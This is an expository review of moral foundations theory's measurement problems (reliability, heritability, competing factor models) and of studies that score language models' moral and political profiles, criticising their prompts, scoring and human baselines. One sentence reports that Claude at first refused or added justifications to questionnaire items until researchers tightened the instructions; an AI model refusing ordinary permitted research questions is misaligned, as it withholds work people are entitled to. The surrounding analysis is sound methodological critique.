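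Haidt replied on the website of his book, The Righteous Mind (2016). He accepted that the design suited the questions and that Smith and colleagues had described the theory fairly. But he objected to the first wave's improvised, ultra-short measure, which he considered so poor that nothing could be concluded about stability and little about heritability.

The arithmetic supports Haidt on stability. The first measure had ten items, which allows only two per foundation, and the second had 20. Suppose that any two items on the same foundation correlate at .20. A two-item score then has a reliability of .33, and a four-item score has one of .50. Even if nobody's morals changed, the two scores would correlate at only

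√(.33 × .50) = .41

An observed correlation of about .40 would be compatible with completely stable moral concerns. The low stability in this study is therefore weak evidence that moral concerns change, though it does show that such short scales cannot track them.

In *Ideology Justifies Morality*, Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019) found that ideology consistently predicted moral scores in two panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, and one nationally representative survey. They argue that ideology is itself intuitive, emotional and partly genetic, as Haidt says the foundations are. The psychology behind ideology may therefore also drive moral choices that have little to do with politics.

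Panel studies give better evidence of causal direction than a single survey, but unequal measurement error can bias their results. Suppose that morals and ideology correlate at .60, that neither ever changes, and that neither affects the other. The ideology measure has a reliability of .90 and the moral score one of .50. If a researcher predicts each second-wave score from both first-wave scores, the coefficient from ideology to morals is .24, and the one from morals to ideology is .05. Ideology appears to drive morals only because the moral score is noisier. The first moral score measures moral concern imprecisely, so ideology, which correlates with that concern, helps predict the second moral score. MFQ subscales often have low reliability, so a panel analysis has to correct for measurement error before it can establish a direction.

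An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher decides what changes. The political scientist David Ciuk rewrote MFQ items to include cues about parties and other groups. According to Zakharin and Bates, people's endorsement of the items depended on whether the cue matched their own party, which suggests that politics influences moral answers.

The experiment shows less about the foundations in general. Someone who condemns disrespect toward one party's president but excuses it toward the other's may still care about authority as much as before, and think only one of the presidents deserves respect. The standard items name no parties, but they mention authority, tradition and the respondent's country, and people may think of political examples when they answer. A 2013 study by Jeremy Frimer and colleagues found that liberals and conservatives relied on common foundations when they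 judged influential people, so the political gap depends partly on what the questions are about.

Together, these studies make it likely that politics affects how people answer moral questionnaires. They don't rule out an effect in the other direction, which measurement error would hide more than it would hide the effect of politics.

### Heritability and the choice of factor model

The dispute over heritability shows most clearly how a factor model can change a substantive conclusion. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait between people that genetic differences account for. Twin studies estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. The usual rough estimate is twice the difference between the two groups' correlations, so if identical twins correlate at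 .50 and fraternal twins at .30, heritability is estimated at .40.

Random error in a score counts as a non-genetic influence, so it lowers the heritability estimate. If the true heritability of a moral concern is .50, a score with a reliability of .33 has a heritability of .17. If a shared upbringing has no effect, identical twins would then correlate at .17 and fraternal twins at .08. With 300 pairs of each kind, that difference is about as large as its standard error, so a study would usually fail to detect it.

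Two members of the original team returned to the question in *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* (2020), this time using moral dilemmas, and found that people's responses were heritable. Twin studies can evidently detect genetic influences on moral judgment, so the earlier null result was due to either the foundations or how they were measured.

The two researchers also reanalysed the foundation scores in ways that deliberately favoured heritability, ignoring the five-factor structure and dropping every item on which fraternal twins were at least as similar as identical twins. The estimates were only .12 to .14 for the ten-item measure and .23 to .24 for the 20-item one, and models without any genetic influence fit just as well. They took this as confirmation of the null result, but noisy measurement of a heritable trait would also produce estimates that rise with the number of items. If true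 heritability were .50 and items correlated at .20, two-item scores would have a heritability of .17 and four-item scores one of .25. These figures are close to the reanalysis estimates partly by luck, since the reanalysis didn't keep the five subscales.

Zakharin and Bates (2022) instead used a common pathway model in two twin studies with 2,020 participants. This model first estimates a factor from what several scores have in common, then divides the variation in that factor into genetic and environmental parts. The factor excludes noise specific to one score, so that noise no longer lowers the heritability estimate. Genetic differences accounted for 49% of the variation in the individualizing factor and 66% in the binding factor. The model also needed a general factor across all the foundations, and genetic differences accounted for 40% of its variation.

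These results conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to. A loyalty score calculated from a few answers may show hardly any heritability, while a binding factor estimated from several scores shows a lot. The two figures describe different quantities, so someone who reports only the first will reach a different conclusion about whether morality is innate than someone who reports only the second.

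The 2022 analysis also only partly supports moral foundations theory. It found genetic influences specific to care, fairness and purity, but not to loyalty or authority. The general factor could again be a habit of agreeing with statements, and that habit could be heritable. Another twin analysis complicates the division into two broad groups. Most of the genetic variation in loyalty was shared with care and fairness, but most of its variation due to a common upbringing was shared with authority and purity. An ordinary factor analysis of answers mixes these two patterns, so it can't show that they differ.

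High heritability wouldn't settle the question of direction either. Political attitudes are also partly heritable, and the same genes might affect both.

Whether a study finds a link between moral foundations and politics can depend on how strictly the researcher tests the factor model. Bidwell's (2020) master's thesis, *Murky Morality*, used MFQ answers from 1,261 Facebook users. His preregistered models missed their thresholds for fit, so he concluded that the data did not support the predicted difference between liberals and conservatives. Yet the estimated effects of politics on the foundations were all in the predicted direction, and an exploratory comparison of individual respondents gave tentative support. A researcher who had added up the items without testing the model could have reported the same data as a successful replication.

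### Guessing a person's politics from a profile

In one of the studies in *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* (2024), authority scores correlated at .50 with political orientation, which is higher than the pooled figure. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, so authority scores account for a quarter of the variance in political orientation and leave three quarters unexplained.

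The same study reports how the five scores correlate with each other, and from these correlations we can calculate that together they account for about 35% of the variance in political orientation, equivalent to a correlation of .59. The gain over authority alone is limited because loyalty and purity largely measure what authority already does, correlating with it at .69 and .70.

Another way to express these figures is the share of people whom a single guess would place correctly. Suppose someone guesses that everyone with an above-median authority score is more conservative than the median person, and everyone else less. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the share of correct guesses is

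1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A random guess at whether someone is liberal or conservative would be right half the time. For care and fairness, a high score leads to a guess of liberal rather than conservative.

| Score | Correlation (absolute) | Shared variance | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care, pooled outside the US | .15 | 2% | 55% |
| Fairness, pooled outside the US | .24 | 6% | 58% |
| Loyalty, pooled outside the US | .28 | 8% | 59% |
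| Purity, pooled outside the US | .36 | 13% | 62% |
| Authority, pooled outside the US | .39 | 15% | 63% |
| Authority, trade-offs study | .50 | 25% | 67% |
| All five scores, trade-offs study | .59 | 35% | 70% |

Even with all five scores from a sample with fairly strong correlations, about three in ten guesses about political orientation are wrong. Extreme scores are more informative. At the pooled correlation for authority, someone two standard deviations above the average has about an 80% chance of being more conservative than the median person, but only about one person in 44 scores that high.

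A correlation can support a theory about groups and still be almost useless for predicting an individual's political orientation. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (2026) set .15 as the smallest correlation that would support its predictions about ideology. That threshold is reasonable for testing a theory, but two measures correlated at .15 share only about 2% of their variance.

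The scores are more closely related to some narrower attitudes than to political orientation. In the trade-offs study, authority and purity correlated at .66 and .69 with right-wing authoritarianism, a measure of support for strong authorities and conventional morals. Some of that correlation reflects overlapping content, since both questionnaires include items on obedience and tradition. A high authority score is therefore better evidence that someone holds authoritarian attitudes than that they call themselves conservative, and it is even weaker evidence of their views on taxes.

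Guessing a person's politics from their authority score also requires a comparison group. Without knowing the population the person belongs to, we can't tell whether the score is above or below the median, or how strongly authority scores relate to politics in that population.

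## Moral and political profiles reported for language models

Researchers have given moral questionnaires to many language models and described some as conservative, some as liberal, and many as closer to Americans than to other people. Researchers take several steps to get from a model's raw answers to such a label, and a different choice at any step can change the label.

### How a profile is made

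Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave the MFQ-30 to four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM. Many later studies follow much the same procedure:

1. The prompt explains the task, lists the ratings from 0 to 5, and shows an example item that already has a rating. The example's rating varies from call to call, so that no single number biases the answers.
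2. Each call contains one item, so the model's earlier answers can't influence later ones.
3. The researchers repeat each item 50 times.
4. The most common of the 50 answers becomes the model's answer, and the standard scoring key turns the 30 answers into five scores.
5. For each human group, the researchers add up the five absolute differences between the model's scores and the group's averages. The group with the smallest total is the one the model resembles most.

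The prompt has to get the model to answer. Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, found that Claude at first refused or added justifications, so they tightened their instructions until it complied. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, told models never to use words such as "cannot" or "however", and not to include negative sentences about the subject. But the lowest option on the MFQ-2 is "does not describe me at all". A model that took the rule literally might avoid that option and score higher on every foundation.

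Some studies also describe their rating scales inconsistently. The example prompt in Münker's *Political Bias in LLMs* (2025) labels ratings from 0 to 5 but allows only responses from 1 to 5, which rules out strong disagreement. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues describe a scale from 1 to 6, but their published prompt asks for 0 to 5. In *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026), models imitating 25 chief executives rated relevance from 0 to 5 and agreement from 1 to 6. The study reports totals from 0 to 30, but three items of each kind add up to between 3 and 33 unless the agreement ratings were recoded.

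Majority votes and means can differ a lot. Suppose a model answers an item with 5 in 26 of 50 calls and 0 in the other 24. The majority vote is 5 and the mean is 2.6. If two of the fives become zeros on another day, the majority vote drops to 0, which lowers the foundation's average by .83, while the item's mean falls only to 2.4.

Repeating a questionnaire more times makes the estimate more precise, but only for the model and prompt used. Aksoy compared 400 runs in Western languages with 400 in other languages and found a significant difference in GPT-3.5's equality scores (p = .012), although the averages were 2.66 and 2.74. A significance test that treats 400 runs of one model as if they were 400 respondents doesn't show whether the difference would remain if the prompt were reworded.

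The last choice is the human comparison group. Abdulhai and colleagues used three samples: 1,613 anonymous internet users, American students, and 478 South Korean students. They divided each sample into liberals, moderates and conservatives. For each sample, the table shows which political group was nearest to each model, with the total distance in brackets.

| Model | Anonymous internet users | American students | South Korean students |
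|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Babbage | Conservative (3.23) | Conservative (2.60) | Conservative (3.30) |
| GPT-3 Curie | Conservative (4.77) | Moderate (3.75) | Conservative (3.50) |
| GPT-3 DaVinci2 | Conservative (1.23) | Conservative (2.57) | Conservative (2.57) |
| GPT-3 DaVinci3 | Conservative (2.77) | Moderate (2.62) | Moderate (1.82) |
| PaLM | Moderate (2.75) | Moderate (1.53) | Conservative (0.90) |

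Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the models mostly resemble conservatives. No model was nearest to liberals in any sample, but for three of the five models, the nearest political group depends on the sample, and some margins are tiny. PaLM's distance was .900 from Korean conservatives and .933 from Korean moderates. A one-point change on a single item can alter a distance by .17, five times that margin.

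The human samples used for comparison also have problems. The anonymous users, from the first study in Graham and colleagues' 2009 article, answered only the relevance questions, whereas the language models answered both halves of the questionnaire. The South Korean students, to whom three of the five language models came closest overall, appear to be the 2012 sample in which the five-factor model fit especially badly.

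### Results from chat models

Later studies tested newer models, and several switched to the MFQ-2. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of those below. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) asked models to answer as people from 19 countries.

| Study | Models | Instrument | Sampling | Human baseline | Main reported finding |
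|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith-Vaniz and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek, Vicuna | Moral statements only | Seven combinations of model and temperature | US liberals and conservatives, 2009 | No consistent political lean |
| Münker, political personas | Open-weight models, up to 176 billion parameters | MFQ | 50 runs per persona | Same three samples as Abdulhai and colleagues | Closer to liberals |
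| Münker, country personas | Two sizes each of Llama, Mistral and Qwen | MFQ-2 | 50 runs per country | 19 nations | Models flatten cultural differences |
| Aksoy | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1, Mistral NeMo | MFQ-2 in eight languages | 100 runs per language | 100 people in each of six languages | Scores vary by language and model |
| Haslett and colleagues | Ten American and ten Chinese models | MFQ-2 and 19 items from the World Values Survey | 20 runs per condition | 515 Americans and 517 Chinese for the MFQ-2 | All models closer to Americans |

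Smith-Vaniz and colleagues found that the models agreed more strongly than both liberals and conservatives with the statements for all five foundations. The models scored higher than liberals by between .18 points (care) and 1.70 (purity), and higher than conservatives by between .48 (authority) and .97 (fairness). Smith-Vaniz and colleagues leave open whether models tend to answer such scales affirmatively or whether the prompt caused the higher scores. This is hard to judge because their two scales differ, and an uncorrected shift of one point would be larger than eight of the ten differences.

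The shape of the profile doesn't depend on such a shift. If we subtract the average excess from all five foundations, the remaining differences add up to 2.59 for liberals and .60 for conservatives. The models' average profile therefore looks much like the human conservatives' profile, moved up the scale. Consistent with this, the models' neutral answers were within .34 points on every foundation of the answers they gave when told to respond as a conservative, but about 1.6 points higher on authority and purity than those they gave as a liberal. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues report no lean because the neutral answers matched neither human group, which is correct for the raw scores.

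Similar doubts about the general level of agreement apply to Münker's study of countries. Five of the six models were furthest from the human answers when they imitated Japanese people, and Münker suggests that models have particular difficulty with East Asian morality. But Japan mostly had the lowest averages in the human data and Egypt the highest, so a model that agrees with most statements will be close to the Egyptian answers and far from the Japanese ones, whichever country it is imitating. Llama 3.1 8B had a distance of .62 for Egypt and 3.84 for Japan. The exception, Mistral 7B, was nearest to Japan (1.71) and furthest from Egypt (4.79), as we would expect from a model that gives low ratings throughout.

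The distances are also hard to interpret. Münker calls them mean absolute differences, but seven of the published values exceed 4, the largest difference possible on a scale from 1 to 5. The distances may be squared differences, which the study of political personas used.

The published figures also don't support all of Münker's conclusions. Münker reports that the models represent Western countries better than others, yet the average distance was larger for the five European countries (1.57) than for the five African ones (1.42). Ireland (1.96) and New Zealand (1.77) had larger distances than every African country. Münker also writes that answers for different countries were mostly indistinguishable. That was true of Mistral 7B, where 34 of the 36 items showed no significant difference, but for the larger Mistral model and both Qwen models, between 32 and 34 items differed significantly.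 These differences may still be much smaller than those between real populations, as Münker's charts of human and model averages suggest for Llama 3.1 8B.

Aksoy changed the language of the questionnaire instead of assigning a nationality. All four models scored higher on care, loyalty and purity in English, French, Spanish and Russian than in Arabic, Farsi, Chinese and Japanese. Aksoy takes these differences as a sign of cultural bias. For Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo, however, all six scores were higher in the first group of languages, so those two models may simply have agreed more readily in some languages than in others.

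Haslett and colleagues also object that models score higher on purity in Western languages, whereas cultural adaptation should produce lower scores, because other work had found that models resemble Westerners partly in giving purity low ratings. Haslett and colleagues think it more likely that models handle moral questions less well in languages with less training data.

Aksoy's division of languages into Western and non-Western also fits the human data poorly. The Spanish-speaking countries in that dataset are all in Latin America, and the English-language respondents almost certainly include Kenyans, Nigerians and South Africans. So a model that matches the English-language average may not match the values of rich Western countries.

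None of the models in the table is newer than 2025. Two studies from 2026 add profiles made with other instruments. *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) found similar profiles across six models from different developers, with a few exceptions. It used vignettes, as did *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) measures each model's baseline profile in Norwegian, then tries to change it by putting a persona description before the questions. It presents the questionnaire as a way to compare the moral profiles of models and humans.

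### Conservative or liberal

*AI Psychometrics* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) reported the best-known conservative result. The study tested models related to BERT, a type of language model that researchers mostly use to classify text. Such models can't take instructions in a chat, so the researchers used zero-shot classification, with models that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each questionnaire item, the model calculated the probability that each answer option followed from the item, and the researchers combined these probabilities into scores.

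The models that Pellert and colleagues tested put more emphasis on loyalty, authority and purity than politically moderate Americans do. The researchers note that people with conservative views usually stress these foundations. On another questionnaire, the same kind of model showed little affirmation of gender diversity, which also fits a conservative profile. The researchers left out GPT-3, GPT-4 and ChatGPT because such models' answers vary from run to run and depend on the order of examples.

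Most studies of chat models report a liberal slant. Haslett and colleagues cite three, although those relied largely on questions about politics rather than moral foundations. Among the studies in the table, Münker's work on political personas has the clearest liberal result. The average squared distance was .665 between models with a liberal persona and human liberals, and .972 between models with a conservative persona and human conservatives. These figures measure how well models imitate each side, and a model could imitate liberals better without having liberal views of its own when it answers without a persona. Münker also reports a smaller average distance to liberals across all personas, which is better evidence of a slant. The faulty instruction to answer from 1 to 5 probably didn't create this smaller distance, since it prevents models from rejecting statements about purity or authority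 as firmly as a liberal might.

Part of the disagreement probably reflects real differences between the models. BERT-type models and the early GPT-3 versions learned mainly from predicting text, while companies train chat models further on human feedback about which answers are better. Abdulhai and colleagues found that DaVinci2 was closest to conservatives, whereas DaVinci3, a model from the same family that they believed OpenAI had trained with such feedback, was closest to Korean moderates. They suggest that the feedback may have corrected a slightly conservative bias in the training text, but the two models may have differed in other ways too.

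But scoring can also make a model look conservative when its answers express no conservative views. A model that ignores the items' content and answers 3 every time scores 18 out of 30 on each foundation. That is above moderate Americans' averages for loyalty, authority and purity, which range from 12.6 to 16.5, and below their averages for care and fairness, which are just over 20. By Pellert and colleagues' reasoning, this model would look conservative, because conservatives score more evenly across the foundations than liberals do.

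Weak models are the most likely to rate different items alike. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute DaVinci2's resemblance to conservatives to its fairly even weighting of the five foundations. Pellert and colleagues found that one model hardly distinguished between Schwartz's ten values, and another did so only somewhat more. A model that is poor at telling the items apart can therefore produce the same profile as one with a conservative outlook. This may also explain why the neutral answers that Smith-Vaniz and colleagues collected were high on everything and followed a conservative pattern, even though they came from chat models.

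The results also depend on how a model is questioned. A classifier's score for "agree" as a continuation of a statement about chastity measures how two pieces of text relate. A chat model's rating of the same statement is the answer its training favours when someone asks for its opinion. That rating is closer to what users encounter, but it also reflects what developers consider an acceptable reply. The published studies differ in their models, prompts and scoring all at once, so they cannot show how much of the conflict comes from the models themselves. To find out, researchers would have to question the same models in both ways, score them against the same human groups, and check whether the answers follow the content of the items.

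Whatever the prompt, a model's answers may also reflect questionnaire material in its training data. The MFQ-30 and many discussions of it are online, and Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3's training data may have included completed questionnaires, mostly from conservatives. *Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations* gives such leakage of human norms, along with sensitivity to wording, as a reason to avoid direct questions, and instead compares the words that people and models associate with moral terms.

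### How the papers describe the questionnaire

The five foundations of moral foundations theory did not come from factor analysis, and most later analyses found that the five-factor model fit the data poorly. Papers on language models rarely mention the dispute over this model, and some report the opposite of what the evidence shows. Abdulhai and colleagues, for example, call the theory "extensively validated" and present it as a factor analysis of the foundations behind most of the variance in people's moral intuitions.

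Abdulhai and colleagues searched for prompts that would increase one of DaVinci2's scores relative to the others, and the results should have raised doubts about whether the foundations are separate in the model. They could not find a prompt that increased fairness without also increasing care. The prompt that increased purity most, about some people being more important than others, reads more like a statement about authority. They remark that these pairs of foundations may be correlated in the model. Exploratory analyses of human answers also repeatedly merge care and fairness.

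In the developers' 2011 study, the CFIs all fell well short of the usual cut-off, and the Eastern and Western respondents all answered in English. Zangari, Greco and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models*, nevertheless write that the study found that the five-factor model emerged consistently across diverse cultures. They do mention that the fit in a Swedish study was not optimal, which understates how poor it was.

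*The Ethics Engine* (2025), which describes software for giving psychological tests to language models, states that research has validated the theory across diverse cultural contexts. Its references include the New Zealand study and the one by Doğruyol and colleagues. Both favoured five factors, but neither supports comparing average scores across cultures.

Researchers who use the MFQ-2 often know about the older questionnaire's problems but assume that the revision solved them. Aksoy lists several studies in which the five-factor model failed across cultures, then credits the MFQ-2 with "demonstrated measurement invariance" and says that it gives consistent results in diverse populations. Aksoy doesn't mention that Atari and colleagues made an exception for purity, and compares purity scores across languages in the same way as scores for the other five foundations. Aksoy does describe the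 MFQ-2's validity as an assumption in the paper's limitations, and notes that the questionnaire is still new.

Münker lists the wrong foundations in the methods section of the country study. The list has care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty, which are the original five plus the candidate sixth, but the MFQ-2 has equality and proportionality instead of fairness, and no liberty scale. The table of results by item and the appendix use the correct names, so the mistake probably didn't affect the scores. It could still mislead readers looking for the models' views on liberty, which the study didn't measure. Münker also calls the questionnaire well established and extensively validated, although it had been published just two years earlier.

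Errors also spread when papers summarise each other. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* cites Abdulhai and colleagues for the finding that models' moral foundations are inconsistent, but they reported that the scores were relatively stable across unrelated conversations. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) more carefully attributes Pellert and colleagues' finding of a conservative profile to models like BERT. Without that detail, a reader could take it as a finding about chatbots.

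### Comparing items instead of foundations

Haslett and colleagues avoid most of these difficulties in their main analysis by not calculating subscale scores. They treat each person's or model's 36 answers to the MFQ-2 as one list of numbers and standardize it to have an average of zero. They then calculate the cosine similarity between a model's list and a person's, which for lists standardized this way equals the ordinary correlation across the 36 items. A model that rates every item exactly one point higher than a person does has a similarity of 1 with that person, so a general habit of agreeing with items does not affect the similarity.

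The similarity depends only on which individual statements a respondent rates higher than others, so it doesn't require a factor model. It stays the same if the loyalty items measure patriotism and something else, or if loyalty and authority are a single dimension.

All 20 models were more similar to American than to Chinese respondents, by .175 on average. The gap was no smaller for Chinese models when they answered without a persona. Asking in Chinese or telling a model that it was from China had little effect (below .02). The gap was larger, about .30, on the 19 ethical questions from the World Values Survey, which ask how justifiable acts such as divorce or euthanasia are. On these questions, it was only slightly smaller for Chinese models.

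Some of the gap could arise because the Chinese answers vary more from person to person, which would lower their similarity to any fixed profile. One sign of this is that the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. But Haslett and colleagues found that this difference in similarity was much larger for all 20 models, so the greater variation can explain only a small part of the gap.

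Haslett and colleagues used the foundations only to find which items cause the gap. They removed the six items of one foundation at a time and recalculated the similarity. Removing the care items narrowed the gap by .056, about a third, and no other foundation had a comparable effect. Americans and models rated care statements above all others, while Chinese respondents gave them only average ratings. Even this step depends little on the factor model, because someone who rejects care as a separate foundation can still read the result as one about six statements on compassion and suffering.

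Haslett and colleagues suggest that models rate such statements higher because developers in both countries train them to be harmless. The researchers didn't test that explanation. The comparison also assumes that each statement means the same thing to Americans, Chinese people and language models. A person who agrees that they are "empathetic toward those people who have suffered" is describing a feeling, but a model that agrees may be describing how it writes to users.

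## How one set of answers gives different profiles under different factor models

Two language models can get the same loyalty score even though they disagree on most of the loyalty items. The factor model determines which answers the researcher combines, and therefore whether the profile shows that disagreement. The examples below use invented answers, and all scores are means on the MFQ-30's scale from 0 to 5.

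### Three invented cases

Model A answers 1 to the two loyalty items about country (love for one's country and pride in its history) and 4 to the four about family, team and group. Model B answers 3 to all six. Both total 18, with a mean of 3.0. The self-scoring form of *The Moral Foundations Questionnaire* lists 16.0 as the average total for moderate Americans, so by the usual reading the two models are equally loyal, and slightly more loyal than the average moderate American.

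The seven-foundation model of Zakharin and Bates groups the two country items with an authority item about whether a soldier should obey an order he disagrees with. Suppose A answers 1 to this item and B answers 3.

| Scale | Items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty, standard scoring | All six loyalty items | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Loyalty to country | Love of country, its history, the soldier | 1.0 | 3.0 |
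| Loyalty to clan | The four items on family, team and group | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The authority scores change too. If A and B give the same answers to the other five authority items, the soldier item puts A a third of a point below B on authority under standard scoring. Under the seven-foundation model, that item counts toward loyalty to country instead, so A and B tie on hierarchy, the new name for authority.

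These means only approximate the seven-foundation model, because every item in that model also loads on several broader factors. The item on the country's history loads negatively on the left-right tilt factor, so scoring with the full model would attribute part of A's low answers to a left-wing tilt instead of weak loyalty to country.

In the second case, Model C answers the two halves of the questionnaire differently. It rates all three authority considerations as extremely relevant (5) but answers 1 to the three authority statements. These answers are compatible, because someone can think disorder matters morally and still reject the statement that men and women have different roles. Model D answers 3 to all six items. Both models score 3.0 on authority. A study that used only the relevance half would give C a score of 5.0, and one that used only the statements would give it 1.0, while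 D would score 3.0 in both.

In a factor model with method factors, the meaning of this split depends on C's answers to the other 24 items. If C answers 5 to every relevance item and 1 to every statement, the method factors account for the whole difference, so the split isn't evidence about authority in particular. If C answers 3 to all the other items, format can't explain the split. The ten-factor model that Curry and colleagues tested treats the two halves as separate measures, so it would then give C two authority scores, 5.0 and 1.0.

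Item format affects the overall level of a standard profile more than its shape. Three of the six items for each foundation are relevance items, so a habit that raises every relevance answer by one point raises all five means by 0.5. The shape changes only if the habit affects some relevance items more than others.

In the third case, two foundations merge into one scale. Model E answers 4 to every authority item and 2 to every purity item, and model F does the reverse. Harper and Rhodes's final traditionalism scale has nine items: three from authority, four from purity, one on love of country and one on respect for private property. If both models answer 3 to the last two, E scores 2.89 and F scores 3.11. The models differ by two points on each of the original scales but by only .22 on the merged one, and F scores higher only because the merged scale has one more purity item than authority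 items.

Merging the two scales loses little information about people, because few people answer like E or F. In the second sample of Harper and Rhodes, authority and purity scores correlated at .68 and had standard deviations of .98 and .91, so the gap between a person's two scores (authority minus purity) had a standard deviation of about .76. The average gap was .63 points. E's gap is 1.8 standard deviations above that average, and F's is about 3.5 below it. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, about one person in 4,000 has a gap as extreme as F's, so a sample of 322 people would usually include nobody like F. If many language models answered like E or F, a factor analysis of models would need separate authority and purity factors, even if an analysis of people did not.

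### Four claims that a profile can carry

Researchers use profiles to support four kinds of claim, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Example for model A | Is a factor model necessary? | Population that must supply the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model answered | A answered 1 to the item on its country's history | No | None beyond the model's own runs |
| A summary index of the answers | A's mean over six items is 3.0 | No, but the choice of items and weights needs a reason | None for the calculation |
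| A latent value behind the answers | A values loyalty moderately, and this produced its answers | Yes | Language models, and also people if the claim compares the two |
| A prediction of conduct | A will protect an employer from a whistleblower | Not necessarily | Language models with known scores and known conduct |

The difference between an index and a latent value is what psychometricians call the difference between formative and reflective measurement. In reflective measurement, the construct causes the answers, as in the factor equation x = λf + e. In formative measurement, the answers make up the construct:

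C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆ + ζ

Each weight w sets how much an item contributes, and the disturbance ζ covers any part of the construct that the items miss. Socioeconomic status is the usual example, since income and education make up a person's status rather than both being caused by a hidden status.

*A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) advises researchers to choose between reflective and formative models by considering the direction of causality, whether the items are interchangeable and vary together, and how the items relate to other variables. Interchangeability matters most here. Dropping an item from a formative index changes what the index means, whereas dropping one from a reflective scale only makes the measurement less precise. If we drop the two country items, A's loyalty score rises from 3.0 to 4.0 and B's stays at 3.0, so the items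 are clearly not interchangeable for A.

Treating the loyalty score as formative therefore suits A's answers, but it gives up moral foundations theory's interpretation of the score. The theory is reflective, because it holds that intuitions come first and produce the judgments. A formative index also needs a justification for making attachment to country a third of loyalty, and correlations between the items can't provide one.

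Estimating the weights from data creates a further problem. Howell, Breivik and Wilcox (2007) discuss interpretational confounding, in which a construct's empirical meaning comes to differ from the meaning its name suggests. Suppose researchers in one study choose the weights that best predict attitudes to the military, which are .40 for each country item and .05 for each of the others. A then scores 1.6 on loyalty and B scores 3.0. In another study, the weights that best predict reluctance to report a colleague are .05 for each country item and .225 for each of the others. A now scores 3.7 and B still scores 3.0. Both indices would be called loyalty, but they would rank the two models in opposite orders. Fixed equal weights prevent this, but they are arbitrary.

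### What a latent value requires

To claim that a latent value lies behind a language model's answers, a researcher needs a factor model that holds in a population that includes the language model. Researchers can define that population in at least two ways. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* distinguishes studies that treat each model as one individual from studies that treat a single model as a population, by collecting its answers under many prompts or personas. Factors from many models describe how models differ from each other, while factors from many personas describe how one model's answers change with the role it plays, which may have little to do with how it answers by default.

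In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) find no consensus on which of these is the right unit. They also ask what a representative sample of language models would be. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many of them derive from a few pre-trained models, so there are far fewer independent respondents.

Comparing a model's latent value with people's requires measurement invariance as well. Sühr and colleagues use a definition by the psychometrician William Meredith:

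F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X stands for the answers, ξ for the latent value, g for the group and F for the distribution of answers. If we already know how much a respondent values loyalty, learning that it is a language model should not change the answers we expect. The item on the history of one's country probably violates this condition, because a model has no country.

Even a factor model that fits language models' answers well would not show that the models have stable dispositions. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) asked models whether an item measures a particular value or personality trait, and concludes that they can infer what an item measures from its text alone. The models' questionnaire answers clustered by construct, but the probabilities they assigned when generating text did not. A model could therefore answer six loyalty items consistently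 because it recognises the topic, without having a stable disposition. For this reason, Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, adopts a stricter criterion, under which the attribute must exist in the system and changes in it must cause changes in the score.

A score that predicts what models do is useful even if it doesn't reflect a latent value. But researchers have to show that it predicts behavior in language models, since a correlation between authority scores and conservatism among people is evidence only about people. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* describes work of this kind, in which researchers accurately predicted models' safety scores from values expressed in free text instead of questionnaire answers.

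The choice of factor model can still affect how well a score predicts. Wormley and colleagues found that, among people, accounting for item format changed how strongly the foundations correlated with many attitudes. If some conduct depends on loyalty to country, a standard loyalty score gives the same prediction for A and B, so it must be wrong about at least one of them if they behave differently.

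### Whether profiles inherit the instability

The strongest argument against model profiles is that they depend on a scoring key that factor analyses of people don't consistently support. Six answers count as a measure of loyalty only because the key groups them under that name. The questionnaire was designed for people, so evidence about people has to justify the grouping, and among people the grouping is unstable. Giving the same questions to language models can't supply the missing justification. On this argument, nobody is justified in treating a model's loyalty score as its level of loyalty.

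Sühr and colleagues argue more broadly that even a well-calibrated human test loses its calibration when the population changes. They compare giving psychological tests to language models with attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Lin likewise treats validity as a property of an interpretation of scores, so interpreting scores from a new kind of respondent requires a new justification. He notes that human factor models of personality also fit language models' answers poorly.

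If they are right, even a perfectly stable human structure would not validate model profiles. The instability adds a different problem because it leaves researchers without a definite hypothesis to test on models. They can choose between three, five or seven foundations, so when one structure fails a test, they can always try another. Sühr and colleagues take from the psychologist Paul Meehl the principle that a theory should face a serious risk of refutation, and profiles rarely do. Researchers can call a model human-like if its scores match people's, and say it has a different profile if they don't.

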